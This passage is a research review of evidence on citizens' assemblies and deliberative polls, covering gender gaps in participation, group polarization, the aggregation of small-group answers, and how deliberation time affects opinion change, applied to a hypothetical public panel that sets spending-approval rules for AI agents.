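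People who spoke more also seemed more influential to the others. After the discussion, each member privately named the most influential person in the group. No lone woman came first under majority rule. Where women were in the minority, a woman came first in 13% of groups under majority rule and 25% under unanimity. Differences in speaking time accounted for an estimated 59% of the effect of group make-up and decision rule on the gender gap in influence.

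Karpowitz and colleagues found that whether a person's initial preference matched that of the group's majority had no significant effect on how much they spoke, so unusual opinions do not explain why the lone women spoke less. The finding is mildly encouraging for people with minority views, but the groups were discussing a fairly technical choice between ways of sharing money. People may find it harder to be the only one at the table with an unpopular moral opinion.

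Assemblies usually set quotas so that about half of their members are women, and a table of five would often have two or three. In the experiment, men spoke more than women in all four conditions with two or three women, by 4 to 9 percentage points, although the gap could be due to chance in groups with two women that decided by unanimity. Having equal numbers of women and men on the panel therefore does not guarantee them equal speaking time at the table.

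The secret ballot protected votes but not speaking time, so it did not prevent these gaps. Interruptions may partly explain them. *Gender Inequality in Deliberation* (Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, 2014) found that when groups had few women and decided by majority rule, interruptions of women were more often negative than positive, and these women then lost influence. When groups decided by unanimity or had many women, positive interruptions outnumbered negative ones.

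However, the unanimity rule that gets dissenters to speak may also make it harder for them to keep dissenting. Karpowitz and colleagues cite research on mock juries by Hastie, Penrod and Pennington, in which people changed their views during discussion more often under unanimity than under majority rule. An assembly could try to avoid this problem by asking each table to hear from everyone and letting it report disagreement, but these experiments did not include such a rule.

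Each condition had only six to ten groups, so individual figures in the table could easily be off by a few points. Karpowitz and colleagues also recruited only white, non-Hispanic participants and used no moderators. Kennedy and colleagues found a different pattern among more than 1,600 people in 275 online sessions, where a trained moderator guided a discussion by text and nobody could interrupt. Women and men did not differ significantly in how much they took part, but non-white participants and the oldest participants contributed less. These sessions were not a randomised experiment, and many of the participants were students, so it is unclear whether the moderator, the text format or the kind of people who took part closed the gender gap.

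### Averaging the answers of small groups

Small tables may also produce better answers to factual questions. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment with 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires. They answered eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five and discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

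Most of the analysis used the 280 groups with complete data. The average of four groups' answers, which came from 20 people, had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 individuals' first answers. A second chance to think explained little of this, because second answers to questions that nobody had discussed improved by less than 3%. In a follow-up with 100 students, the average of four groups' answers was also more accurate than the average of the whole audience's first answers.

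Discussion made answers more similar within each group but more different between groups. Navajas and colleagues found that averaging post-discussion answers from people in different groups gave 26% less error than averaging the same number of answers from complete groups. The average of five revised answers, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of everyone's first answers. For factual questions, a panel therefore gains from having many separate tables, because an error that spreads around one table doesn't reach the others.

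The questions in this experiment had answers that anyone could check. Navajas and colleagues limit their conclusion to general-knowledge questions on which nobody has a reason to vote strategically. A person gains nothing by exaggerating the height of the Eiffel Tower, for example. But if a panel averages its members' preferred spending limits for an AI agent, someone who wants a limit of $100 has a reason to ask for zero to pull the average down.

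A later experiment gives another reason for caution. Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2025), in *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, repeated the exercise with 125 groups of four in text chatrooms and again found that groups' answers were more accurate than averages of their members' first answers. They looked for the reason in the recorded conversations and found that the more accurate groups tended to break the question into parts. For example, a group might estimate that the Eiffel Tower is about 350 metres tall by reasoning that it is about as tall as a building with 100 floors, each about 3.5 metres high.

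Breaking the problem down was weakly associated with smaller errors (a correlation of −0.20). Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues then tested this method in a randomised experiment with 60 groups. Groups told to break the problem down were more accurate than those told to combine their initial answers.

A panel could use the same method for part of the question about purchases. Members could estimate how many approval requests a user would get in a week, how long each would take and how many mistaken purchases the requests would prevent. That would give them the minutes lost and the money saved, but they would still have to decide how many minutes of interruption are worth one dollar. Neither breaking the problem down further nor averaging their answers would settle that. Averaging can cancel out factual errors because some people guess too high and others too low, but people who want a limit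 of zero and people who want $500 are not making opposite errors about a true limit of $250.

Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019) ran a similar experiment on moral questions in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*. They asked 3,288 people in one study and 582 in another to rate, from 0 to 10, how acceptable certain actions were, including abortion after 20 weeks of pregnancy. Depending on the scenario, between 34% and 56% chose 0 or 10. Participants then formed groups of three and had two minutes to agree on a rating or report that they couldn't.

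Groups whose members started further apart agreed less often. Groups agreed more often when the person with the middle opinion was confident and the person with the lowest rating was not. The person with the middle opinion also had the most influence on the agreed rating, especially when confident. If three people start at 0, 9 and 10 and manage to agree, their rating will probably be well above their average of 6.3, because the middle opinion is 9. The person who started at 0 would have little effect on the result.

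The experiment can't show that agreement improved the groups' answers, because there is no correct rating to compare them with, but it does show that an agreed figure can hide a wide range of opinion. If a group reports that an agent should be able to spend $100 without asking, the developer can't tell whether all the members wanted roughly that amount or whether one confident member with a moderate view persuaded two others. The developer could tell by collecting each member's private figure before and after the discussion.

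## Polarization and opinion change after discussion

If a developer collects private answers before and after a discussion, some will almost certainly have changed. The changes can take several forms, and people use "polarization" for more than one of them.

Suppose eight people rate how often an AI agent should ask before buying something, from 0 (never) to 10 (every time). They discuss the question at two tables.

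| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Table A | 5, 6, 7, 8 (average 6.5) | 7, 8, 8, 9 (average 8) |
| Table B | 2, 3, 4, 5 (average 3.5) | 1, 2, 2, 3 (average 2) |

Both tables showed group polarization, because each table's average moved 1.5 points further in the direction it already leaned, away from the midpoint of 5. The members of each table also converged, as the range of their answers narrowed from three points to two. The gap between the two averages doubled from three points to six. The average of all eight people stayed at 5, so a developer who saw only that figure would think the discussion had changed nothing.

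These outcomes don't always occur together. If the people at table A had finished at 5, 5, 6 and 6, they would have converged and their average would have moved, but towards the middle. In politics, "polarization" often means a widening gap between two camps, such as Republicans and Democrats. Group polarization concerns a single group, and it can happen while the gap between camps shrinks.

### Why like-minded groups become more extreme

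The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy* that group polarization, which he calls a "striking but much neglected phenomenon", is a danger for deliberative bodies. His argument relies on two mechanisms.

One explanation for polarization is a lopsided pool of arguments. If six of the eight people at a table want an agent to ask before every purchase, and each person knows one argument for their own side that nobody else has thought of, a member of the majority will hear five new arguments for asking and two against. Someone who weighs these arguments fairly may well become more cautious, even without social pressure. The imbalance can also grow during discussion. Sunstein (2000) quotes a description of group members becoming reluctant to mention information that contradicts an emerging consensus.

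The other mechanism is social comparison, in which people notice where others stand and adjust their own position to keep the group's approval. This resembles the conformity of Asch's lone dissenters, but it can also affect people in the majority. A member who arrived thinking of themselves as cautious may find that the others are more cautious, and shift further in that direction to match them.

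Organisers would need different remedies for the two mechanisms. Balanced briefings, outside experts and a mix of opinions would expose members to more arguments, while letting members answer privately would reduce the social reward for agreeing.

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes an experiment on like-minded groups in Colorado. The researchers recruited 63 people from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. Small groups from each city briefly discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, without a moderator, and had to reach a joint verdict. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative.

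The later article *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) reports that even group members' anonymous opinions became more extreme and more alike, so participants were not just saying what their neighbours wanted to hear. But there were only 63 participants, in about ten groups of six, and all of them came from two cities chosen for their politics.

Discussion can also favour one side because that side's arguments are easier to make. *Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000) studied more than 500 mock juries of about six people each. The juries' awards were systematically higher than the amount their median member had favoured beforehand. Schkade and colleagues attribute this to a "rhetorical asymmetry" that gives arguments for higher awards an advantage. A similar asymmetry might affect a panel on purchases by AI agents, since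 a story about an agent that spent someone's rent money is more vivid than a few seconds saved on each of a thousand purchases. Seating equal numbers from each side at every table would not remove that advantage.

### What happens in deliberative polls

Deliberative polls have produced very different results from those in Colorado. Researchers pooled data from 21 of these polls, held in Britain, the United States, the European Union, China, Australia and Bulgaria. The data covered 139 policy issues and 5,736 people in 372 small groups of about 15. Each group discussed several issues, giving 2,601 cases of one group discussing one issue.

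Groups moved towards the nearer extreme in 45% of these cases, slightly less often than expected by chance. On average they moved towards the midpoint by about 2% of the length of the scale. Members converged in 60% of cases, but usually only a little. People changed their minds by an average of a fifth of the scale, but not in the pattern Sunstein describes.

The researchers also found that groups moved towards the initial opinions of their male, better-educated or richer members in slightly under half of cases. Men's larger share of the discussion, which Karpowitz and colleagues measured in groups of five, therefore doesn't necessarily pull a group towards men's opinions.

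However, a deliberative poll is a weak test of Sunstein's claim. Its organisers assign a varied sample to groups at random, so many groups start near the midpoint and have little initial leaning for discussion to amplify. Some groups lean one way only because of chance variation in how people answer, and these tend to move back toward the midpoint when members answer again. The analysis counts this movement as moderation. The pooled results show that deliberative polls seldom polarize their groups, but they don't show that the same procedure would have prevented polarization in Boulder.

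Sunstein's theory doesn't predict polarization in evenly divided groups. Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2013), in *Deliberation within and across Enclaves*, quote Sunstein as expecting members to shift towards the middle when a group contains equally opposed subgroups who listen to one another and don't hold rigidly to their positions. Sunstein and the supporters of deliberative polls therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

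### America in One Room

The best-known deliberative poll on partisan issues is America in One Room, held in Dallas in September 2019. Over a long weekend, 526 registered voters discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021, *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*). They met in moderated groups of about 13 and questioned panels of experts in sessions attended by all participants. A control group of 844 people answered essentially the same questionnaire over the same period but had no briefing or organised discussions.

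Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 to 10. Fishkin and colleagues classified 26 of these as extremely polarized because most Democrats and most Republicans were on opposite sides of the scale, and at least 15% of each party chose the most extreme answer on its side. After the weekend, the two parties were closer together on 22 of the 26. The change was statistically significant compared with the control group on 20.

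| Proposal | Democrats' average | Republicans' average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 | 2.92 → 2.41 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| A Green New Deal | 8.08 → 7.94 | 3.49 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

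Some of these changes were large. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and Democratic support for the higher minimum wage fell from 82% to 59%. Democrats' feelings towards the other party also warmed by 13 points on a 100-point scale, and Republicans' by 14, while the control group's hardly changed.

These results concern the gap between parties, which can narrow even as a group polarizes. On the trade agreement, a group split evenly between typical Democrats and typical Republicans would have started at an average of 5.7 and finished at 7.4. The parties moved closer together, but the group as a whole would have moved further in the direction it already leaned. On the minimum wage, the same group would have moved from 5.8 to 4.5, crossing the midpoint. To tell whether discussion made a panel more extreme, a developer would therefore need the average for each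 table as well as the gap between camps.

People who started at 0 or 10 became more moderate on all 26 proposals. Some of this was inevitable, because someone at 10 can only stay there or move down. The same limit applied to the control group, and the participants' change remained significant on all 26 proposals after the researchers allowed for the control group's change. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 less polarized proposals, so the method mainly reduced large disagreements.

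Fishkin has an interest in the success of his own method, but the large control group makes it hard to attribute the changes to news events or repeated questioning. Comparing the two groups can't show which part of the weekend caused the changes, because participants received a briefing, a moderator, experts and contact with people from the other party, while the control group received none of these.

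### Like-minded groups with a moderator

In 2012, Grönlund and colleagues tested whether the procedures of a minipublic would prevent polarization among people who agree. They surveyed a random sample of adults around Turku, Finland, about immigration, excluded those with moderate views and invited volunteers from both sides. They randomly assigned the volunteers to like-minded groups, mixed groups or a control group that only filled in questionnaires. Most discussion groups had eight members, and the mixed groups had four from each side. Every discussion group had a factual briefing and a moderator, who enforced rules about respecting others and giving reasons. The groups discussed immigration for about three and a quarter hours, not counting lunch.

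The table shows average attitudes on a scale from 0 (against immigration) to 14 (in favour). The last column subtracts the change in the control group, where opponents of immigration moved up by 0.50 points and supporters moved down by 0.51.

| Participants | People | Before | After | Change | Change relative to controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents, like-minded groups | 42 | 5.05 | 5.73 | +0.67 | +0.17 |
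| Opponents, mixed groups | 44 | 4.33 | 6.12 | +1.80 | +1.30 |
| Supporters, like-minded groups | 77 | 10.44 | 10.73 | +0.29 | +0.80 |
| Supporters, mixed groups | 44 | 9.95 | 9.90 | −0.06 | +0.45 |

*Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?* (2015), the published version of the study, reports as its main finding that opponents of immigration became more tolerant even in like-minded groups. They did, but opponents in the control group moved almost as far in the same direction without attending anything. The difference between the two groups was only 0.17 points and could easily be due to chance. Still, the like-minded opponents did not polarize, which counts against the strongest form of Sunstein's prediction.

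Supporters of immigration in the like-minded groups changed little in raw terms, but supporters in the control group became less favourable to immigration. After the same adjustment, the like-minded groups therefore finished 0.80 points further towards their own side on a 14-point scale, which is mild group polarization. The moderator, briefing and rules seem to have limited polarization in the other camp but not prevented it among supporters.

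The comparison with controls is imperfect. Only 86 of the 183 opponents invited to the event came, compared with 121 of 183 supporters, and the opponents who stayed away held stronger views. The opponents in the control group also started lower on the scale than the like-minded opponents, so they had more room to move up.

Mixing had the largest effect on opponents of immigration, who moved by 1.80 points in mixed groups and 0.67 in like-minded ones. But opponents in mixed groups started with lower scores, and the two sets finished only 0.39 points apart, a difference that chance could explain. Supporters in mixed groups barely changed. All the significant changes among participants were towards a more favourable view of immigration. Of the 86 opponents, 27 crossed the midpoint, and no supporter did. Grönlund and colleagues suggest that deliberation may favour arguments from general moral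 principles over those based on prejudice. Alternatively, some opponents may have given the answers they thought the researchers would approve of.

The presence of immigrants in a group mattered as well as its balance of opinion. Opponents whose group included an immigrant became more favourable to immigration than other opponents did. *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?* (Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2017) compared the participants who became more extreme with those who became more moderate. Both had similar social backgrounds, knowledge and feelings, so organisers could not have used a recruitment questionnaire to predict who would polarize. Participants in groups with few immigrants were more likely to become more opposed to immigration. The discussion groups on AI purchases might likewise need someone who has lost money to a faulty agent, or someone who relies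 on an agent because of a disability, as well as equal numbers for and against.

### A secret ballot or a common statement

Like participants in deliberative polls, members of the 2012 Finnish groups gave only private answers. If writing a joint text causes people to converge or polarize, the reassuring results above might not apply to citizens' assemblies, which write one.

In November 2006, Grönlund, Setälä and Herne tested whether the way a group makes its decision affects how its members' opinions change. In their experiment, 135 randomly invited people discussed whether Finland should build a sixth nuclear power plant. The participants read background information, heard from an expert panel and then deliberated in small groups. Half of the groups decided by secret ballot and half wrote a common statement. All the groups had a moderator and rules for discussion, so the main difference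 was in how they decided. The researchers found no systematic difference in opinion change between the two methods.

This experiment is the most direct evidence that a joint text need not distort members' private opinions, but it was small. Even if members of the same group had not influenced one another, about 68 people in each half would be enough to reliably detect only a difference of roughly half a standard deviation or more. A common statement about one power plant also requires less bargaining than a text covering dozens of rules, where members might trade support on one rule for support on another.

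### Which differences could explain the results

The Colorado groups polarized clearly, while the moderated groups did so weakly or not at all. The table compares the conditions.

| | Colorado | Finland 2012, like-minded | Finland 2012, mixed | America in One Room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People per group | About 6 | 8 | 8 | About 13 |
| Opinions in the group | Similar | Similar | Evenly opposed | Varied |
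| Moderator | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Balanced briefing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Joint verdict | Yes | No | No | No |
| Private answers afterwards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Group discussion per topic | Brief | 3¼ hours | 3¼ hours | About 1½ hours, plus experts |

Participants in all four conditions gave private answers, and the Colorado groups still became more extreme, so they alone cannot explain the disagreement. Private answers may work better when nobody has stated a conclusion aloud before they are given. Moderators in deliberative polls discourage people from announcing which policy they favour, and the groups hold no votes. In Colorado, people gave their final private opinions after their group had reached a verdict.

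The mix of opinions probably explains part of the disagreement. It is the only feature in the table that researchers varied at random within one event, and the opponents in Finland moved more in mixed groups. But the like-minded opponents in Finland, unlike the Colorado groups, did not polarize, so something else about the Finnish event, or about immigration as a topic, must also have mattered.

The difference could still be due to the moderator, the briefing, the joint verdict or the time allowed, since Colorado differed from the other events on all four. The nuclear power experiment suggests that a joint verdict makes little difference when a group already has a moderator and a briefing, but it doesn't show what a joint verdict does without them. None of these researchers gave some like-minded groups a moderator and others none, or gave some groups half an hour and others three hours, while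 keeping everything else the same. The evidence supports using the procedures together, so an organiser who drops one to save money can't be sure that the rest will still work.

*Deliberation and Polarization* describes a more recent laboratory experiment in which 216 people divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation. They worked in like-minded or mixed groups that decided either unanimously or by taking the median. This design can separate the effect of the group's mix from that of the decision rule, though dividing a sum of money is a narrower task than writing a policy.

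None of these experiments varied group size. The groups that polarized most were the smallest, but they were also like-minded and unmoderated, so their size may not have contributed. A direct test would compare groups of six and twelve with the same mix of opinions and the same moderators, materials and time per person.

Smaller tables are more often lopsided by chance, even when the panel as a whole is balanced, which is one reason to expect size to matter. If the public is evenly split on a question and organisers seat people at random, at least three-quarters of the members will be on the same side at 29% of tables of eight, 15% of tables of twelve and 8% of tables of sixteen. If lopsided tables polarize, some will move one way and some the other, which widens the gap between tables without much changing the panel's average.

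Organisers can avoid this by seating equal numbers from each side at every table, as the Finnish researchers did in their mixed groups. They could then keep smaller tables, where the most talkative person has less influence, without losing balance. Balanced seating works best when a question has two clear sides.

### Learning or pressure

A change of opinion can reflect learning, pressure or both, and its direction doesn't show which. A person may move to the middle just to avoid an argument, while another may take a more extreme view for a good reason, such as learning that agents often make expensive mistakes. Even so, Lindell notes that researchers usually regard moderation as desirable and polarization as suspect. In the Finnish experiment, Lindell and colleagues found that people who became more extreme learned during the event, as did those who became more moderate, and that group pressure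 had little influence on either group.

In the Finnish experiment, participants answered 43% of the questions on a factual quiz about immigration correctly before the event and 63% afterwards. The like-minded and mixed groups learned about equally, so agreeing with one another did not reinforce people's factual mistakes. But the gains came on questions the briefing had covered, so they are mostly evidence that people paid attention to it and don't show that the discussion itself taught anyone much.

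Participants' knowledge gains also did not predict how their attitudes changed. If learning the facts in the briefing had made people more favourable to immigration, those who learned the most should have moved the most. Participants may instead have learned something a quiz doesn't measure, such as how a policy affects others at their table. Consistent with this, people who believed that those who disagree with them might have good reasons moved further towards favouring immigration.

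Knowledge did matter in another Finnish study. Before a referendum on merging the municipalities of Korsholm and Vaasa, a citizens' jury wrote a statement summarising key facts and the main arguments on each side, and researchers sent it to other voters. They tested whether the statement worked by increasing knowledge, serving as a trusted source or helping people see the issue from new perspectives. *An increase in knowledge changed voting intentions in the referendum*, from the University of Turku, indicates that the evidence favoured knowledge. These voters read the statement without joining the discussion, so group pressure could not have changed their minds.

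Lindell also cites studies in which people who knew less changed their opinions more. This could be a sign of learning, since they had more to learn, but it could equally mean that they held their opinions less firmly and deferred to people who sounded well informed.

Researchers can also examine what people say. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links opinion change to people's selective uptake of well-reasoned arguments, and warns that standard measures of polarization may miss the resulting patterns. Uptake of good arguments is closer to the goal of an assembly than a quiz score is. However, the correlation doesn't prove that the arguments changed people's minds, because articulate people may also be confident and well liked.

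Pressure can also keep people from changing their minds. In the mixed groups in Finland, participants who felt that others interrupted or dominated, or who found it hard to listen to disagreement, moved less towards favouring immigration than the rest. An organiser who looked only for conformity would have missed this, because these people seemed to be keeping their own views.

A control group can rule out some explanations for opinion change that are unrelated to the event. In Finland, the controls' attitudes moved by half a point in each camp, perhaps because the survey made people think about immigration, or because people chosen for strong answers tend to give milder ones the second time. Without a control group, organisers would have attributed these changes to the event, or missed the polarization they hid.

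To separate the effects of information from those of discussion, organisers also need a group that receives the briefing but doesn't deliberate. Fishkin and colleagues cite two such comparisons, including *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, and report little or no change among people who only received information. This may not hold everywhere, because in Korsholm reading a statement was enough to change some people's voting intentions.

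When organisers privately ask members for their spending limits and reasons before and after the discussion, they could also ask for the best argument against each limit. If a member moves from $0 to $100 and can explain the arguments for and against the new limit, that is better evidence of learning than if the member's only reason is that the group agreed, although people can invent reasons afterwards.

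### How long changes last

In Finland, the changes in opinion were still present three weeks later. The opponents of immigration in mixed groups kept their new opinions, and those in like-minded groups had become slightly more favourable still, finishing at 6.15 compared with 6.32 for the mixed groups. By then, 34 of the 86 opponents had moved to the favourable side of the scale. This suggests that they were not just going along with the group to avoid disapproval, because people who do that should return to their old opinions soon after they leave it.

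Changes of opinion seem to fade over longer periods. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of the America in One Room participants ten months after the event. It combines each person's answers on the 26 polarized proposals into a single score from liberal to conservative. These scores had moved considerably over the weekend but had largely returned towards their starting points, and the remaining difference from the control group appeared to "wash out". This doesn't show that the original changes were insincere, because forgetting would produce the same pattern as the end of social pressure. The follow-up also took place during a bitter election campaign, which may have moved people back towards their parties' positions.

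Other effects lasted longer. Participants followed the 2020 campaign more closely than the control group and were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to. A year after the event, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points in participants' voting intentions, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the larger lead to greater political engagement, which does not mean that participants kept the policy opinions they formed in Dallas.

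Fishkin and colleagues argue that the return to earlier opinions doesn't undermine a public consultation, because its purpose is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh. That is reasonable if a developer wants a considered judgment on a rule. It is less helpful if the developer also wants users to accept the rule, since most users will never hear the arguments that persuaded the panel. If even panel members have returned to their earlier opinions ten months later, the developer can expect many users to object to the rule. Sending members the same questionnaire again after a few weeks and after several months would show how much of their support lasted.

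## Trials and evaluations of shorter and longer assemblies

Most experiments on opinion change compare people who deliberated with people who didn't. Researchers have seldom compared shorter deliberation with longer deliberation, which is the comparison an organiser needs when choosing between one day and four. A randomised experiment on this is hard to run because few people will let a researcher decide at random whether they give up two hours or a whole weekend.

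### A randomised trial, from two hours to twenty

The strongest evidence comes from a 2012 trial funded by the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a US government body, and described in *Effectiveness of public deliberation methods for gathering input on issues in healthcare* (Carman, Mallery and colleagues, 2015). The trial tested four ways of consulting the public on whether patients and doctors should be free to make any health decision, whatever the medical evidence shows, or whether society should sometimes set limits.

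| Method | Hours | People per group | Schedule | Experts | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief deliberation | 2 | 12 | One meeting | None | 1 |
| Online deliberative poll | 5 | 12 | Four weekly teleconferences | Three, with recorded answers | 1 |
| Community deliberation | 6 | 12 | Two meetings a week apart, with online discussion between | Two, online | 2 |
| Citizens' panel | 20 | 24–30 | Two and a half consecutive days | Seven, in person | 5 |

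The researchers recruited 1,774 people in four parts of the United States, and 1,338 took part. Of these, 961 joined one of 76 discussion groups and 377 only read the briefing at home, which took about an hour. Everyone received the same reading materials, so the trial measured what deliberation added to reading alone.

To allow for people who couldn't spare 20 hours, Carman and colleagues asked each person which methods they were willing to attend and required them to accept at least two. They drew lots to decide who would deliberate and who would only read, then randomly assigned each deliberator to one of the methods they had accepted.

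Participants answered seven factual questions and rated statements about medical evidence on a scale from 1 to 5, both before and after taking part. The last three columns of the table below show each method's effect compared with reading alone, adjusted for participants' characteristics. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

| Method | Correct answers | Added knowledge | "Knowing the evidence is important" | "Evidence should outweigh preferences" |
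|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 39.8% → 47.9% | | | |
| Brief deliberation (2 hours) | 39.6% → 52.2% | 4 points* | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Online poll (5 hours) | 36.6% → 47.4% | 0 points | 0.14* | 0.00 |
| Community deliberation (6 hours) | 39.3% → 50.9% | 3 points | 0.11* | 0.10 |
| Citizens' panel (20 hours) | 36.1% → 53.3% | 7 points* | 0.27* | 0.23* |

The longest method had the largest effect on all three measures, but knowledge did not rise steadily with time. People who spent five or six hours gained slightly less than those who spent two. Members of the citizens' panel spent ten times as long as people in the brief deliberation but gained less than twice as much knowledge. Each estimate has a standard error of about two points, so even this three-point difference could be due to chance.

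The article also reports a combined effect on knowledge of 0.14, or 14 points, but this appears to be the sum of the four separate effects. The methods added about 3.5 points each on average.

The results on attitudes favour the citizens' panel more clearly. Its members moved 0.23 points further than those in the brief deliberation on both statements in the table, a difference that is probably too large to be chance. On another question, whether medical research matters more than a doctor's knowledge of the patient, the two-hour and six-hour methods had statistically significant effects and the panel did not, although all three estimates were close to 0.2.

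A larger shift doesn't necessarily show better judgment. Using medical evidence is central to the agency's mission, and the panel's members questioned seven experts in person. They may have come to value evidence more because they heard from more people who value it.

The comparison also overstates how much more time panel members had for each question. They divided their 20 hours among five case studies, or four hours each. The online groups spent five hours on one case, and the brief deliberation groups spent two. All the groups discussed whether patients should travel to a large regional hospital with better results or use a smaller local one, and none of the methods significantly changed average attitudes on that subject. Carman and colleagues suggest that the case was complex because a policy that improved surgery could harm the town that lost its hospital. An average can also stay the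 same when people change their minds in opposite directions.

The methods differed in more than time. The citizens' panel had twice as many people, more experts and more cases, while the online groups never met in person. The trial therefore can't show what a group of twelve would have achieved in 20 hours. The people assigned to the panel had all said they could give up two and a half days, so they may have been more interested in the subject than the average person in the reading group. Only 98 people attended the panels, in about four groups, so the panel estimates are less precise than the others.

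The factual questions covered only the reading materials, so they did not measure what participants learned from experts or from one another. Carman and colleagues therefore consider their estimate of learning conservative, especially for the methods that used experts.

Carman and colleagues also found that the correlation between the answers of people in the same group was mostly below 0.02 in the trial. The earlier margins of error were calculated with an illustrative value of 0.1. At 0.02, a panel of 100 seated at tables of ten would have a margin of error of ±10.6 points instead of ±13.5. The trial's groups had facilitators who followed a written guide, and members answered privately, so the correlation might be higher at tables with less structure.

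### When opinions change during an event

Researchers can also study the effect of deliberation time by asking participants for their opinions partway through an assembly. In March 2002, 133 people from New Haven, Connecticut, and surrounding towns attended a weekend deliberative poll on two local issues. One was whether to expand, maintain or end passenger flights at the airport. The other was whether towns should share the property tax they collect from new businesses.

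Farrar and colleagues randomly assigned half of the 16 discussion groups to discuss the airport on Saturday morning and tax sharing in the afternoon, and the other half to do the reverse. Everyone returned to both issues on Sunday. Participants answered the same questions before the event, after the Saturday morning session and at the end. By the second questionnaire, everyone had received the briefing and met their group but had formally discussed only one issue.

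The table shows how far average opinion moved, on scales from −1 to 1. For tax sharing, a positive number means opinion moved away from local control and towards voluntary or state-encouraged sharing. For the airport, it means opinion moved towards ending the service.

| Issue and period | Discussed tax sharing first | Discussed the airport first |
|---|---|---|
| Tax sharing, up to Saturday midday | +0.31 | −0.01 |
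| Tax sharing, rest of the weekend | +0.09 | +0.32 |
| Airport, up to Saturday midday | +0.09 | +0.17 |
| Airport, rest of the weekend | No real change | No real change |

On tax sharing, people hardly changed their minds until they discussed the issue, even though they already had the briefing. Those who discussed it on Saturday morning made more than three-quarters of their total change then, although they returned to the subject on Sunday. For a single unfamiliar question, a few hours of discussion may therefore achieve most of what a weekend would.

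Both halves had changed their views on the airport a little by Saturday midday, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Farrar and colleagues think participants had already made up their minds. The main local newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport in the previous year and mentioned tax sharing only seven times. J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary from a research network that promotes randomised trials, adds that other deliberative polls have also produced larger changes on less prominent issues. Few people have a settled view on when an AI agent should ask before making a purchase, so that question is probably more like tax sharing than the airport.

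Participants also learned most about whichever issue they were discussing. By Saturday midday, correct answers about tax sharing had risen by 40 percentage points among those who had discussed it and by 6 points among the rest. Each issue had only two questions, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the pattern is clear.

Discussion also made people's rankings of the options more consistent with one another. This matters because majority votes can form a cycle, in which every option loses to another. Suppose a panel considers three rules for an AI agent: always ask before buying, ask only above a spending limit, and never ask. A third of members rank them in that order. Another third prefer the limit, then never asking, then always asking. The remaining third prefer never asking, then always asking, then the limit. Each rule loses to one of the others by two to one, so the result depends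 on which pair the organisers put to a vote first.

Circles can't occur if everyone places the rules in the same order on a scale, such as from most to least cautious, and likes each rule less the further it is from their favourite. Someone who most prefers the rule of always asking would then rank the limit second. The last group in the example breaks this pattern because its members prefer both extremes to the middle.

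On tax sharing, the largest group of participants whose rankings fitted a common scale grew from 52% to 80% of the total over the weekend. On Saturday morning, the share rose by 21 points among those discussing tax sharing and by 7 points among the others. For the airport, the share was already 77% and changed little. A panel choosing between three or more versions of a rule may therefore need some discussion before a vote on them is meaningful.

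In a four-day citizens' jury, twelve jurors considered the future of the Bloomfield Track, a road through the Daintree rainforest in Queensland, Australia. Goodin and Niemeyer, in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, found that jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase than during formal discussion. They argue that thinking privately about evidence is an important part of deliberation and that theorists overemphasise talking.

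This was one jury of twelve, and the information phase came before the discussion. Discussion might have changed jurors' minds just as much if it had come first.

The two findings conflict less than they appear to. In New Haven, each "discussion" session combined small-group talk with questions to a panel of experts, and Farrar and colleagues could not separate the effects of the two. Live questioning of experts may have produced much of the effect in New Haven, just as information did in Queensland. Both results are also consistent with a written briefing being a poor substitute for time spent meeting in person.

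Organisers who are short of time should therefore be reluctant to cut expert sessions to make room for longer table discussions. Members also need quiet time to think before they debate. The rankings in New Haven suggest that discussion is still important for connecting people's reasons with their choices.

Neither the health trial nor the New Haven poll measured how long it takes to draft recommendations, because both measured opinions with private questionnaires. An assembly that writes a joint text needs extra time to propose wording, merge drafts and vote. If organisers take that time from learning or discussion, members may write recommendations on questions they haven't finished thinking about.

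### Nineteen forums of one to four days

In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) compared 19 forums, almost all made up of ordinary citizens, to find out which conditions help people reason together. They measured group reasoning with the Deliberative Reason Index, which tests whether differences in what people want match differences in what they believe and value. They didn't count opinion change as success, since people can change their minds for bad reasons.

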